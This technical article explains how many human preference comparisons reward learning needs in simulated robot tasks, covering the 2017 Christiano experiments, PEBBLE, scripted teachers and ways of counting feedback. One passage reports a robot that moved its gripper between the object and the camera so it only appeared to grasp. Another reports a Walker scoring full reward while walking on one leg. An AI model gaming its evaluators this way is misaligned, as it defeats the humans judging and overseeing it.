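# How much human feedback reward learning needs in simulated continuous control

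## Reward learning from comparisons, and how feedback is counted

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a behaviour by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. The rule by which it chooses actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to maximise the total reward over time. Whoever writes the reward function, the formula that turns states and actions into rewards, therefore sets the task. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes writing a reward function and demonstrating the task as the two most common ways for people to tell a learning machine what to do.

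For many tasks, nobody can write a good formula for the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, where a simple formula over its sensor readings will often reward behaviour that doesn't accomplish the task. Few people could demonstrate the task by steering a robot with many joints and a body unlike their own, but they can often still recognise when it is done well. Reward learning from comparisons relies on that ability. A person watches two short clips of the agent's movements and picks the better one, and a neural network learns from many such choices to predict the reward. The number of choices needed depends on the task, the method and, more than one might expect, how they are counted.

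### Continuous control and its test suites

In continuous control, the agent sets real-valued actions at every time step, such as how hard to drive each joint of a robot, rather than picking from a finite list of moves as a chess program does. Most published work on feedback budgets uses three collections of simulated tasks, all running on MuJoCo, a physics engine that computes how jointed bodies move and collide.

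OpenAI Gym, released in 2016, includes a MuJoCo task called Hopper, in which a one-legged robot should travel to the right. The built-in rewards of Gym's MuJoCo tasks are formulas over distances, positions and velocities, with a penalty for large torques. Christiano and colleagues removed the torque penalty because a person cannot see torque in a video. For Hopper, they told their human judges to look first at how far the robot's centre moves to the right, and to break rough ties by how high the centre is.

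The DeepMind Control Suite, or DMControl, came two years later, in *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018). Nearly all its tasks give a reward from 0 to 1 per step and have episodes of 1,000 steps, so a perfect run scores close to 1,000. In Walker-walk, the agent sets six numbers between −1 and 1 at every step to control a two-legged figure that moves in a vertical plane. The reward combines an upright torso, a minimum torso height and forward speed. The suite remains in use. *V-Simba* (2026) calls it a standard benchmark and counts from 1 to 38 action dimensions across its tasks.

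*Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) provides 50 table-top manipulation tasks for a simulated Sawyer robot arm. To open a drawer, for example, the arm has to reach an object on a sliding joint and move it by pushing or grasping. At each step, the agent observes 39 numbers and sets four, three for the gripper's movement through space and one for the force of its fingers. The reward runs from 0 to 10, with 10 for a solved task, but researchers usually report the success rate, the share of attempts that reach the goal. *Meta-World+* (2025), an updated edition of the benchmark, keeps that measure. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) describes the current version of the tasks, in which an episode lasts at most 500 steps and ends with a yes or no on success alongside the reward.

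All three suites come with a reward function, so researchers studying how to learn without one hide it from the agent and use it afterwards to grade the result. This hidden function is called the true reward, but "true" means only that the benchmark's designers wrote it.

### Why the learner needs a reward model

Suppose a person supplied the reward at every step of a one-million-step run, which is 1,000 episodes on Walker-walk. At three to five seconds a judgment, this would take between about 830 and 1,390 hours (own calculation). Christiano and colleagues call direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and estimate that the amount of feedback must fall by several orders of magnitude before training with human feedback becomes practical.

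Single steps in a simulator are also hard to judge, because each is only a frozen pose and a set of joint commands. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) points out that many joints and a non-human body make it hard to tell whether one state and action are good. A clip of a second or two shows whether the robot is falling or recovering.

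Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips rather than score them, mainly because people find it much easier to be consistent about which of two clips is better than about whether a clip deserves a six or a seven. The scale of rewards also varies a great deal in continuous control, which makes it harder to train a network to reproduce absolute scores than to get only the order right.

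A few hundred human judgments can provide rewards for a million steps because they train a reward model, a neural network that predicts how good each step is. The network generalises from this small labelled sample, so the agent gets a reward at every step without further human effort.

### The training loop

The procedure of 2017 is still the skeleton of the later methods. It has four stages:

1. The agent acts in the simulator under its current policy, and the program stores what happened.
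2. The program cuts pairs of segments from the stored experience and shows them to a person as clips. The person marks one as better, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
3. The program fits the reward model to all the labels collected so far.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible, and the agent goes back to acting.

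Christiano and colleagues ran these stages in parallel, sending clips to the human judges while the agent kept training. Later work often groups the queries into sessions. In *PEBBLE*, which introduced the algorithm of that name, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) paused every 20,000 steps on DMControl. On Walker, they asked 140 queries at each pause, using up their budget of 1,400 in ten sessions.

Collecting labels throughout training matters because old labels become less informative as the agent improves. At the start, an untrained Walker flails on the ground, and the person can only say which kind of flailing is preferable. Those labels teach the reward model little about good walking because they include no examples of it. Once the agent stands up, it enters states where the model's predictions are unreliable, and by maximising predicted reward it will find states where the prediction is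 too high. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the beginning, the model captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part could produce bizarre behaviour. Labels on new behaviour correct the model's predictions for the states the agent now visits.

### From choices to rewards

The person never states a reward, only a preference, so the method needs an assumption that connects them. Nearly all papers here use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for deriving scores from paired comparisons. Write $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ for the two segments and $\hat r(s_t, a_t)$ for the reward that the model predicts at step $t$, in state $s_t$ with action $a_t$. Let $\hat R^1$ and $\hat R^2$ be the sums of predicted rewards over each segment. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first segment is

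$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp(\hat R^1)}{\exp(\hat R^1) + \exp(\hat R^2)}, \qquad \hat R^i = \sum_t \hat r(s_t^i, a_t^i).$$

Chess ratings work in the same way: the difference between two players' Elo points gives the chance that one beats the other.

Fitting the reward model then means making the observed choices as probable as possible. For each label, let $\mu(1)$ and $\mu(2)$ be the weights that the answer puts on the two segments: 1 and 0 for a clear choice, one half each for a tie. If the person declines to compare, the program discards the pair. The cross-entropy loss over the set $\mathcal D$ of labelled pairs is

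$$\mathcal L = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)\in\mathcal D} \Big( \mu(1)\log \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu(2)\log \hat P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \Big),$$

and training changes the network's weights to make it smaller.

Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 3 over the first clip and 2 over the second. Then $e^3 \approx 20.1$ and $e^2 \approx 7.4$, so the model gives a probability of 20.1 / 27.5, or 0.73, that the person prefers the first clip. If the person does prefer it, the loss for this label is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the person prefers the second, the loss is −log 0.27 = 1.31. The gradient on the two sums is also about 2.7 times as large in the second case, because it is proportional to the probability the model gave to the clip the person did not prefer (own calculation). Labels that the model already predicts with confidence change it very little, and much of the later research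 is about how to avoid collecting them.

The formula uses only the difference between the sums, so totals of 103 and 102 would also give 0.73. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the reward, and Christiano and colleagues rescale the predictions to a mean of zero and a constant spread before the agent uses them. They also assume that the person answers at random one time in ten. In the example, this lowers 0.73 to 0.71, and it limits the loss from any single wrong label to about 3.0 (own calculation).

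The formula also limits how much one answer can teach. If the clips in the example are 50 steps long, totals of 3 and 2 mean average predictions of 0.06 and 0.04 per step. One label covers 100 predictions, and because only the sums count, it pushes up the predictions for all steps in the preferred clip equally, including the step where the robot stumbled. The network can learn to predict lower rewards for stumbles only because similar steps appear in many clips, and stumbles are more common in the rejected ones.

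### Three ways to count feedback

Papers state their feedback budgets in queries, where a query is one request for a judgment. Lee and colleagues, for example, count one piece of feedback in PEBBLE as one preference query. Because queries differ in size, one can also count the minutes the person spends, or the labelled steps, which are the simulator steps contained in all the segments judged. For $N$ pairs of segments of length $H$, there are $2NH$ labelled steps.

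The PEBBLE experiments show how much these measures can differ. They used 50-step segments and at most 1,400 queries on DMControl, but 10-step segments and at least 2,500 queries on the easier Meta-world tasks. A program answered the queries in both cases, so the human time below is an estimate that assumes a person would take four seconds per answer.

| Budget in the PEBBLE experiments | Queries | Steps per segment | Labelled steps (own calculation) | Human time (own calculation) |
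|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMControl, largest | 1,400 | 50 | 140,000 | 93 minutes |
| Meta-world, smallest | 2,500 | 10 | 50,000 | 167 minutes |

The Meta-world run uses 1.8 times as many queries as the DMControl run, but only a little more than a third as many labelled steps. The human time in the table is proportional to the number of queries only because it assumes four seconds for every pair. If a person took three seconds to compare the short Meta-world clips and five to compare the longer DMControl clips, the totals would be nearly equal, at 125 minutes for Meta-world and 117 for DMControl.

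The same number of queries can also represent different amounts of labelled data. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), the same Berkeley group's benchmark for preference-based learning, used 25-step segments on Meta-world. A budget of 10,000 queries, which appears in both papers, therefore covers 500,000 labelled steps in B-Pref and 200,000 in the PEBBLE experiments (own calculation).

Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips help more per clip but less per frame, so counting queries favours long clips, while counting labelled steps favours short ones. Their judges needed some time to understand the situation in very short clips, but for longer clips the time per answer grew roughly in line with clip length. The researchers chose the shortest clips for which this held, which lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 simulator steps depending on the task. Minutes of judging time matter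 most to anyone paying the judges, but few experiments report them because few use human judges.

### The scripted teacher

In most of these papers, the answers come from a program called a scripted teacher, synthetic oracle, or simulated teacher. It adds up the true reward over each of the two segments and chooses the one with the larger total. The agent receives only the answers, not the totals, so it has the same information it would get from a person who judged by exactly that standard.

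The practical case for this is strong, because human feedback takes a long time to collect. Lee and colleagues ran each PEBBLE experiment ten times, since results in reinforcement learning vary from run to run. For one method with a budget of 1,400 queries, ten runs on each of the three DMControl tasks require 42,000 queries, which would take a person 35 to 58 hours at three to five seconds per query. On the hardest Meta-world tasks the budget went up to 50,000 queries, and ten runs of a single task would take over 400 hours (own calculations). Comparing several methods at several budgets would take many times longer. *B-Pref* calls real human input "prohibitive" for evaluating methods quickly.

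The scripted teacher also makes it possible to score the agent exactly, because the reward function used to answer the queries can also be used to evaluate the agent. An agent trained on human answers can't be scored this way, since nobody has access to the reward function in a person's head.

What the program lacks is everything that makes human judges difficult. It does not get tired or confused, and it registers differences far too small for a person to see. B-Pref therefore defines a family of less perfect teachers, each of which changes one thing about the perfect one:

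- Stoc picks each segment with the Bradley-Terry probability computed from the true reward, so it often gets close pairs wrong.
- Mistake gives the wrong answer one time in ten.
- Skip refuses to answer when neither segment contains enough reward.
- Equal declares a tie when the two totals are close.
- Myopic gives more weight to the end of the clip. Each step counts 0.9 times as much as the next, which leaves the opening step of a 50-step segment with less than 1% of the weight of the last (own calculation).

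Later work reused these definitions, including *RIME* (2024), a method for learning from noisy preferences. They are still simplified, and the B-Pref paper acknowledges that each may not exactly model real human behaviour. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) tested its algorithm and several rivals with both human and scripted preferences. Most did about equally well with either, but one rival did much worse with the scripted teacher, and the paper warns against treating the two kinds of label as interchangeable. A feedback budget measured with a scripted teacher is best read as the number of perfect answers needed to teach the agent the benchmark's formula.

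### What "needed" means

A statement that a task needed so many queries is shorthand for an experiment of a particular shape. The researchers choose a few budgets, train agents at each, and compare them with an agent that had the true reward at every step. The number needed is the smallest budget tested at which the preference-trained agent comes close to that reference. Christiano and colleagues put the aim as doing nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning while relying on much scarcer feedback. The B-Pref benchmark turns it into a ratio,

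$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average return of the preference-trained agent}}{\text{average return of the agent trained on the true reward}},$$

where the return is the total true reward that an agent collects. If the reference agent scores 900 on Walker-walk and the preference-trained agent 855, the ratio is 0.95. On Meta-world, success rates take the place of returns.

What counts as close enough is a matter of judgment. Neither paper sets a cut-off, and most authors point to whether learning curves meet. Readers can arrive at different budgets from the same curves, depending on whether they require 0.95 or accept 0.85.

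The tested budgets are also widely spaced. The PEBBLE experiments on DMControl used 400, 700 and 1,400 queries. If 1,400 is enough for a task and 700 is not, the number needed could be anywhere between them, and the published figure may be nearly twice that number. If the smallest budget tested is enough, the experiment gives only an upper limit on the number needed.

Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with SAC, and their version of the 2017 method with PPO. In each case, the reference was the preference learner's own underlying algorithm, trained on the true reward. This is the right way to isolate the effect of not knowing the reward, but an agent can match a weak reference and still walk badly. Even a reference that scores well can behave in ways people don't want. The same team found that a Walker trained on the benchmark's own reward earned the maximum score while walking on one leg.

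For behaviours with no built-in reward, such as a backflip, there is no reference agent and no ratio. The feedback "needed" is then the number of queries asked before somebody watched the result and was satisfied.

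## The 2017 experiments as a starting figure

A useful starting estimate for the feedback needed to train a simulated robot is 700 human comparisons per task. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used that many to train agents on eight MuJoCo tasks to nearly the level that ordinary reinforcement learning reached with the true reward. Researchers have since replaced most parts of the system, but the figure is still useful because people, rather than a program, made the comparisons in one set of runs.

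### Eight tasks and their judges

All eight tasks came from OpenAI Gym. In five of them (Hopper, the two-legged Walker, Swimmer, Cheetah and the four-legged Ant), a robot has to travel to the right. In Reacher, an arm has to bring its tip to a target. In Pendulum, a cart has to keep a pole upright, and Double-pendulum adds a second pole on top of the first. The researchers included the single pendulum for comparison, because it was about as complex as the tasks in earlier studies.

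For each task, the 2017 experiments trained one agent on 700 queries answered by people, others on 350, 700 and 1,400 queries answered by a scripted teacher, and reference agents on the true reward. The learning algorithm was TRPO, an on-policy method that updates the policy from fresh experience and then discards that experience. The scripted and reference curves are averages of five runs, while the human curve is a single run.

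Contractors who knew neither the environments nor the algorithm judged six of the tasks. One of the researchers judged Reacher and Cheetah because time was short. The contractors had a sentence or two of instructions per task. For Swimmer, the instructions were that the mark in the middle of the body should move to the right as fast as possible. The Reacher instructions were more exact. They described a penalty that grows faster than distance, since being near the target for part of the clip and far from it for the rest counted as worse than staying at a middle distance throughout.

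Instructions like these specify part of what a reward function would, because the judges applied criteria that the researchers had already settled and written down. Someone still working out what they want from a robot would probably answer less consistently, and the count of 700 queries leaves out the effort of deciding on the criteria.

In the instructions for Pendulum, judges were told to expect many ties, because the pole would often have fallen in both clips. They were also told to expect many "can't tell" answers, which take up a judge's time without adding a label, because the cart would often be off the screen.

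### How close 700 labels came

With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched the reference on all eight tasks. Training on a learned reward gave similar average results but was less stable and more variable. That variation matters to someone with enough labels for only one run, because the reported averages are over five.

At 1,400 scripted labels, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, which surprised the researchers. They suggested that the learned reward was better shaped, meaning that it gave more guidance along the way. A reward model tends to assign positive rewards to whatever usually comes before high reward. For example, if a Walker usually leans forward before a good stride, the model may also reward the lean, so the agent gets credit earlier than under the benchmark's formula.

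In the conference version of the paper, Christiano and colleagues add that small changes in the relative scale of the rewards, or their use of entropy regularisation, might also explain the result. Entropy regularisation is a bonus for keeping the policy's actions varied. They added it when training on predicted rewards so that the agent would keep exploring while the reward model changed. The preference-trained agents differed from the reference in more than the source of their reward, so the result at 1,400 labels is weak evidence that agents can learn more from comparisons than from the formula that generated them.

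Human answers were somewhat less useful than scripted ones. Christiano and colleagues estimated that they were between half as efficient and equally efficient, depending on the task. At the lower end, 700 human answers did about as much as 350 scripted ones, so a task might need twice as many answers from a person as from a scripted teacher.

This conversion is rough because it comes from one human run per task, the method's results vary from run to run, and on two tasks the judge had helped design the experiment. The experiment also could not measure an efficiency below one half, because the smallest scripted budget was 350 and a worse human run would have fallen below the lowest scripted curve, with nothing to compare it to. On Hopper, progress was irregular because one contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule. Real labelling projects are likely to have similar departures,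 which never occur with a scripted teacher.

On Ant, by contrast, human labels clearly beat scripted ones, apparently because of the instructions. The contractors were told to prefer an upright robot, failing that the robot whose centre was higher, and to use speed to the right only to break ties. The benchmark's formula also contains a bonus for staying upright, but it helped the agent less. The human and scripted labels were therefore based on different criteria, and the difference in results reflects the quality of the criterion more than the value of a human label. It also suggests that rewording the instructions can help as much as collecting more labels.

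### 700 queries in steps, footage and minutes

Each clip lasted 1.5 seconds, and an answer took three to five seconds on average. The table uses these figures to convert the budgets into time. For the scripted budgets, the last column shows the time a person would have needed. The table also includes the two behaviours without a reward function, described next, for comparison.

| Budget | Queries | Labelled steps (own calculation) | Footage (own calculation) | Answering time (own calculation) |
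|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest scripted budget | 350 | 10,500–42,000 | 18 minutes | 18–29 minutes |
| Human budget, also scripted | 700 | 21,000–84,000 | 35 minutes | 35–58 minutes |
| One-legged Cheetah | 800 | 24,000–96,000 | 40 minutes | 40–67 minutes |
| Hopper backflip | 900 | 27,000–108,000 | 45 minutes | 45–75 minutes |
| Largest scripted budget | 1,400 | 42,000–168,000 | 70 minutes | 70–117 minutes |

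The number of labelled steps varies fourfold because the simulator fits 15 to 60 steps into a clip, depending on the task, while the judge watches the same length of video. "Under an hour of a person's attention per task" describes these experiments more fairly than any count of steps.

The hour counts only the time spent answering. It leaves out writing the instructions, recruiting and scheduling the contractors, and any runs that failed before the researchers settled on their method.

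### Two behaviours without a formula

Recovering a known reward function is mainly a test of the method. To demonstrate its intended use, the researchers taught two behaviours for which Gym has no reward, using the same settings as before. Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 queries. The Cheetah robot, whose full name is Half-Cheetah, learned to move forward while standing on one leg from 800 queries. Each behaviour took less than an hour of feedback, so answers for the backflip averaged under four seconds each (own calculation).

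The researchers gave this feedback themselves. They knew what they were looking for and how the algorithm would use their answers, so the conditions were favourable. The evidence of success is a set of videos.

OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), includes one comparison with a hand-written reward function for the backflip. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing the function, a short formula that rewards backward rotation, especially when the robot is high off the ground. The robot trained on it could flip, but the researchers found its movement much less elegant than that of the robot trained on human comparisons.

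For the backflip, an hour of human feedback produced a better result than two hours spent writing a reward function. The comparison is informal because the same people wrote the function, gave the feedback and judged the outcome. It is still the comparison that matters in practice, because someone who wants an unusual behaviour has to choose between these two ways of specifying it. Later papers often used backflips as a demonstration, some with far fewer queries.

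### "Less than 1%" of what

Christiano and colleagues report that their method used human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Each interaction is one time step, so the figure is the number of labelled steps divided by the total number of steps the agent took in training.

The arithmetic is easiest to check on the other half of the experiments, in which agents learned to play Atari video games over 50 million steps, with 5,500 human queries about pairs of 25-step clips. The clips contained 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the total (own calculation). For the backflip, OpenAI reports about 70 hours of simulated experience, of which the judge saw about 45 minutes. That is 1.1%, close to the claimed 1% given the rounding (own calculation). For 700 queries to stay below 1%, a run has to last more than 2.1 million steps on tasks with 15-step clips and more than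 8.4 million on tasks with 60-step clips (own calculation).

Christiano and colleagues make bolder versions of the claim elsewhere. They give the share as about 0.1% in the abstract on the conference's website, and in the paper's conclusion they write of reducing the human's interactions by roughly three orders of magnitude. The size of the reduction depends on whether one counts labelled steps or queries. On Atari, the agent took about 180 steps for every labelled step and about 9,100 for every query (own calculation), so a factor of a thousand falls between the two.

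These ratios don't help much in setting a budget, because the denominator depends on how long the agent trains rather than how much the person labels. If the agent trains for twice as long on the same labels, the share halves, but the person has spent just as much time labelling. The denominator is large here because TRPO discards experience. An algorithm that reuses its experience, as later systems do, may reach the same performance in far fewer steps, so its labelled share would be higher even if the person answered the same questions.

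### Design choices behind the figure

Several decisions about the tasks and the reward model affect how far the figure of 700 carries over to another experiment.

**Falling no longer ended the episode.** Gym stops many of its robot tasks when the robot falls over or some other quantity leaves its permitted range. If the predicted rewards are mostly positive, an agent that falls loses the rewards from the rest of the episode, so it can learn to stay upright without any labels about falling. Christiano and colleagues replaced these endings with a penalty in the true reward, which the agent had to learn about from comparisons. Their 700 queries therefore include those needed to teach the robot not to fall. An experiment that keeps early termination may report fewer queries simply because ending the episode already discourages falling.

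**The true reward measured only what a video could show.** Removing the torque penalties made the comparison between human and scripted teachers fairer. With the penalties included, the scripted teacher would have rated robots lower for driving their joints hard, which human judges could not have noticed. The human runs would then have scored lower for a reason unrelated to the number of labels. But without the penalties, these experiments give no evidence about goals that a video doesn't show, such as saving energy or sparing the motors, and more labels of the same kind would not change that.

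Human judges can misjudge whether a robot has reached even a visible goal if the camera is badly placed. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. Each new answer from the judges could have reinforced this mistake until the researchers solved the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth.

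Each query covered a whole clip. To test the effect of clip length, the researchers repeated the robot experiments with single-step segments, using 700 scripted labels and five runs. Performance changed a great deal, and they concluded that single frames would have required significantly more comparisons to achieve the same results. The size of the effect is less surprising when the labelled steps are counted. Seven hundred pairs of single frames contain 1,400 steps, while 700 pairs of clips contain at least 21,000 (own calculation), so the single-frame agents learned from at most a fifteenth as many labelled steps.

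Unlike a person, a scripted teacher can also judge single steps perfectly well, so the case for clips is presumably stronger with human judges than this test could show.

**Each answer was a choice between two segments.** In another variant, the scripted teacher gave the true total reward of each segment, and the reward model learned to predict it. On the robot tasks, this worked much worse than learning from comparisons, even though two totals contain all the information in a comparison and more. Human inconsistency cannot be the cause, because the scores came from a program. The researchers attribute the result to the varying scale of the rewards. More informative answers may therefore not reduce the number needed if the model can't use the extra information.

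**The hidden rewards were simple.** Every true reward was a polynomial of degree two or less in quantities such as positions and velocities, and most were linear. Hopper's observation and action together contain 14 numbers, and a second-degree polynomial in 14 variables has 119 coefficients besides the constant (own calculation). Seven hundred comparisons are a fairly generous number for estimating such a function. The researchers acknowledge that they could have used a simpler method if they had cared only about these tasks.

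The 2017 experiments used neural networks so that the same system could also learn rewards that have no simple formula, such as the reward for a backflip. The system averaged the predictions of three small networks, each with two layers of 64 units. Each network trained on a random resample of the labels, with a fraction of 1/e (about 37%) held out to check for overfitting. That left about 440 of the 700 labels for each network to learn from (own calculation).

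The researchers also spread their queries over the course of training and favoured pairs on which the three networks disagreed. These choices themselves affect how many labels are needed. OpenAI later released code for the method, named RL-Teacher, and a web page for collecting answers. The example command, for Reacher, specifies 175 labels before training begins. That is a quarter of 700, and the researchers had likewise collected a quarter of their labels from an untrained policy in the original experiments.

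### Budgets before 2017

Earlier experiments had often needed far fewer than 700 comparisons. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, needed about 15 rankings to match a method that started from an expert's demonstration, both on driving an underpowered car up a hill and on choosing drug doses for a simulated cancer patient. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, taught a two-link robot to swing up into a handstand with 25 randomly chosen queries. On the hill-climbing car, 50 well-chosen queries did as much as more than 500 random ones. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, needed two comparisons for balancing a pole on a cart and 15 for keeping a bicycle upright. Programs stood in for the expert in all these tests, and the problems were far smaller than those of 2017, with two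 to four numbers describing the state. The learners also had help that the 2017 agents lacked, such as hand-built features or a model of how the system moves, and their queries were often much larger. Each ranking in APRIL covered a whole attempt of up to 1,000 steps, so 15 of them could show the expert 15,000 steps, not far below the 21,000 at the lower end of the 2017 range (own calculation). Christiano and colleagues estimate that judging whole attempts takes about ten times as much human time per answer as judging short clips, so a couple of dozen rankings and 700 comparisons differ much less in human time than in number.

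### Whether fewer labels were worth having

Christiano and colleagues argued that further reductions in human feedback were already bringing diminishing returns, because computing cost about as much as non-expert feedback.

These prices come from the Atari experiments. A rented machine with 16 processors and one graphics card cost about $700 a month, and a training run took about a day, so the computing cost an estimated $25 per run. Five thousand labels took roughly five hours, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. On these figures, labelling still cost more than computing. Halving the number of labels would have saved $18 out of $61, or 30% of the cost of a run, while halving the computing would have saved 20% (own calculation). The saving from fewer labels is modest, but it is little evidence that reducing them further had stopped being worthwhile.

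At the same wage, 700 answers for the robot tasks cost between $4 and $7 (own calculation). At that price, halving the number of queries for a single behaviour is hardly worth weeks of a researcher's time. But the calculation assumes a task that anyone can judge after reading two sentences. If the judge has to be a surgeon or a robotics engineer, the wage may be ten or twenty times higher while the computing costs the same. Labelling also becomes the bottleneck when one person has to teach many behaviours, or has to start again each time the robot or the instructions change. At an hour per behaviour, forty different skills would take a full working week.

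## Exploring before the first query and reusing old experience

The 2017 procedure wastes human effort on early queries about an untrained robot's aimless movements. It also discards experience after one use, so the agent needs a lot of practice and someone has to keep supervising it. Lee and colleagues designed PEBBLE in 2021 to fix both problems by having the agent explore on its own before anyone answers a query and keep learning from all its past experience.

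On three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 scripted labels matched agents trained on the true reward. Hopper also learned a backflip from 50 answers given by the researchers themselves, though that figure is weaker evidence than it looks.

### The algorithm

A PEBBLE run has five stages. The first happens once, and the other four repeat until the budget runs out.

1. **Explore.** For about 10,000 steps, the agent earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states and gets no other reward. The program stores every step in a replay buffer.
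2. **Ask.** Training pauses, and the teacher compares pairs of clips from the buffer.
3. **Fit.** Three networks, each with three layers of 256 units, train on all the labels so far. Their predicted rewards always lie between −1 and 1.
4. **Relabel.** The program recomputes the reward of every step in the buffer with the new reward model.
5. **Practise.** The agent acts, adds to the buffer and improves its policy with SAC, which can learn from old and new steps alike.

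Quadruped, a four-legged robot, had half as many queries per session as Walker, so its labels lasted twenty sessions, or about 400,000 steps (own calculation), instead of ten. After the last session, the agent keeps training with the final reward model.

Exploring for ten thousand steps takes only ten DMControl episodes, and nobody has to watch them. Lee and colleagues also include these steps in their learning curves, so PEBBLE gets no uncounted training.

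### The exploration bonus

The aim of the first stage is to spread the agent's visits over as many different states as possible. A standard measure of spread is the entropy of the visited states,

$$\mathcal H(s) = -\mathbb E\,[\log p(s)],$$

where $p(s)$ is the density of visits around state $s$. Nobody can estimate this density well when a state consists of dozens of numbers, but the distances between stored states give a usable substitute. Let $d_i$ be the distance from state $i$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among $N$ stored states. A ball of radius $d_i$ then holds about $k$ of them. Its volume grows as $d_i^{\,q}$ in $q$ dimensions, so the density is roughly $k/(N c\, d_i^{\,q})$ for some constant $c$, and $-\log p$ is roughly $q \log d_i$ plus a constant. The constants don't affect which behaviour is best, so PEBBLE drops them and pays the agent

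$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert,$$

where $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of $s_t$ in the buffer.

Suppose an agent in a one-dimensional world has visited states 0, 1 and 5, and $k = 1$. States 0 and 1 are each other's nearest neighbours, at a distance of 1, so each gets a bonus of log 1 = 0. The nearest neighbour of 5 is 1, at a distance of 4, so state 5 gets log 4 = 1.39, and the agent learns to go there. Once it has also visited 6, states 5 and 6 each have a neighbour at distance 1, and their bonuses drop to 0. The logarithm also favours even coverage. States 0, 2.5 and 5 would get 0.92 each, while the original three average 0.46 (own calculations).

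In their experiments, Lee and colleagues compared each state with the whole buffer and divided the bonus by a running estimate of its standard deviation, which keeps the bonus's scale steady as the buffer fills.

The bonus does not depend on the task, so an unfamiliar way of falling earns as much as an unfamiliar way of standing. It helps because it makes the first clips more varied and the movement in them more coherent, which gives the teacher a reason to prefer one clip to another.

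### Why relabelling is necessary

SAC, or soft actor-critic, trains a policy together with a second network, the critic. The critic estimates the total future reward the agent will collect if it takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and follows its policy from then on. For each stored step, training moves this estimate towards

$$\hat r(s_t, a_t) + \gamma\, \bar V(s_{t+1}),$$

where $\bar V(s_{t+1})$ is the estimated value of the next state and $\gamma$, here 0.99, is a discount on later rewards. The step can come from a much older policy, which is what makes SAC an off-policy method, unlike TRPO and its successor PPO.

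The target is correct only if the stored reward is still correct. Suppose the first reward model gave a clumsy lunge a reward of 0.6, because lunging is better than lying still, and a later one, trained on clips of walking, gives it −0.4. A buffer that kept the original rewards would hold both values for nearly identical steps. The critic would settle between them, and the agent would keep lunging more than it would if trained only on the current model's rewards.

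Such errors also build up along the agent's path. *RIME* proves that an average error of $\delta$ in the reward can cause an average error of up to $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ in the critic. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, the critic's error can be 100 times the reward's, so rewards that are out of date by 0.05 per step could shift the critic's estimates by as much as 5 (own calculation). Christiano and colleagues avoided outdated rewards by using on-policy algorithms, which train only on new batches scored by the current reward model.

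Relabelling solves this problem and keeps the old experience. The robot's recorded actions and their results don't depend on what anyone thinks of the movement, so only the reward stored with each step needs replacing. That takes one pass of a small network over the buffer, with no new simulation or queries. The critic still needs some training to adjust to the new rewards.

The steps from the exploration stage get their first task rewards in the same way, so the agent can learn from them too. An on-policy learner has already discarded these steps by then, so exploration can help it only through a better starting policy and better queries. Lee and colleagues' version of the 2017 method, which is on-policy, still improved on Quadruped and Walker when they added exploration.

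### Results on locomotion

The comparison of PEBBLE with the 2017 method on Cheetah, Walker and Quadruped used a scripted teacher and ten runs per setting. PEBBLE had 400, 700 or 1,400 queries, and the 2017 method, re-implemented with PPO in place of TRPO, had 1,400 or 2,100. With 1,400 queries, PEBBLE matched the performance of SAC trained on the true reward. The 2017 method fell short of PPO trained on the true reward even with 2,100.

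PEBBLE's 1,400 queries and the 700 of 2017 come from different tests, so they don't show that the newer method needs twice as many. The 2017 agents learned Gym tasks and were compared with TRPO, while PEBBLE had to match SAC on the DMControl versions. The re-implementation of the 2017 method allows a more direct comparison, and it failed on the DMControl tasks with three times the original budget.

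PEBBLE does much worse with few labels. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) reran it on the same three tasks, also ten times each, in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*. It earned between 56% and 86% of the reference return with 500 labels, and between 21% and 38% with 50. These percentages are averages over all of training, so a slow start lowers them even if the agent catches up later. They still suggest that hundreds of labels produce a usable gait on some tasks and a poor one on others.

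### Why manipulation took up to 50,000 queries

On six Meta-world tasks, PEBBLE again matched SAC, but with far more queries. It had between 2,500 and 10,000 queries on Drawer Close, Window Open, Door Open and Button Press, and 25,000 or 50,000 on Drawer Open and Sweep Into, in which the arm sweeps an object into a hole. At three to five seconds an answer, 50,000 queries would take a person 42 to 69 hours, spread over about 390 sessions (own calculation).

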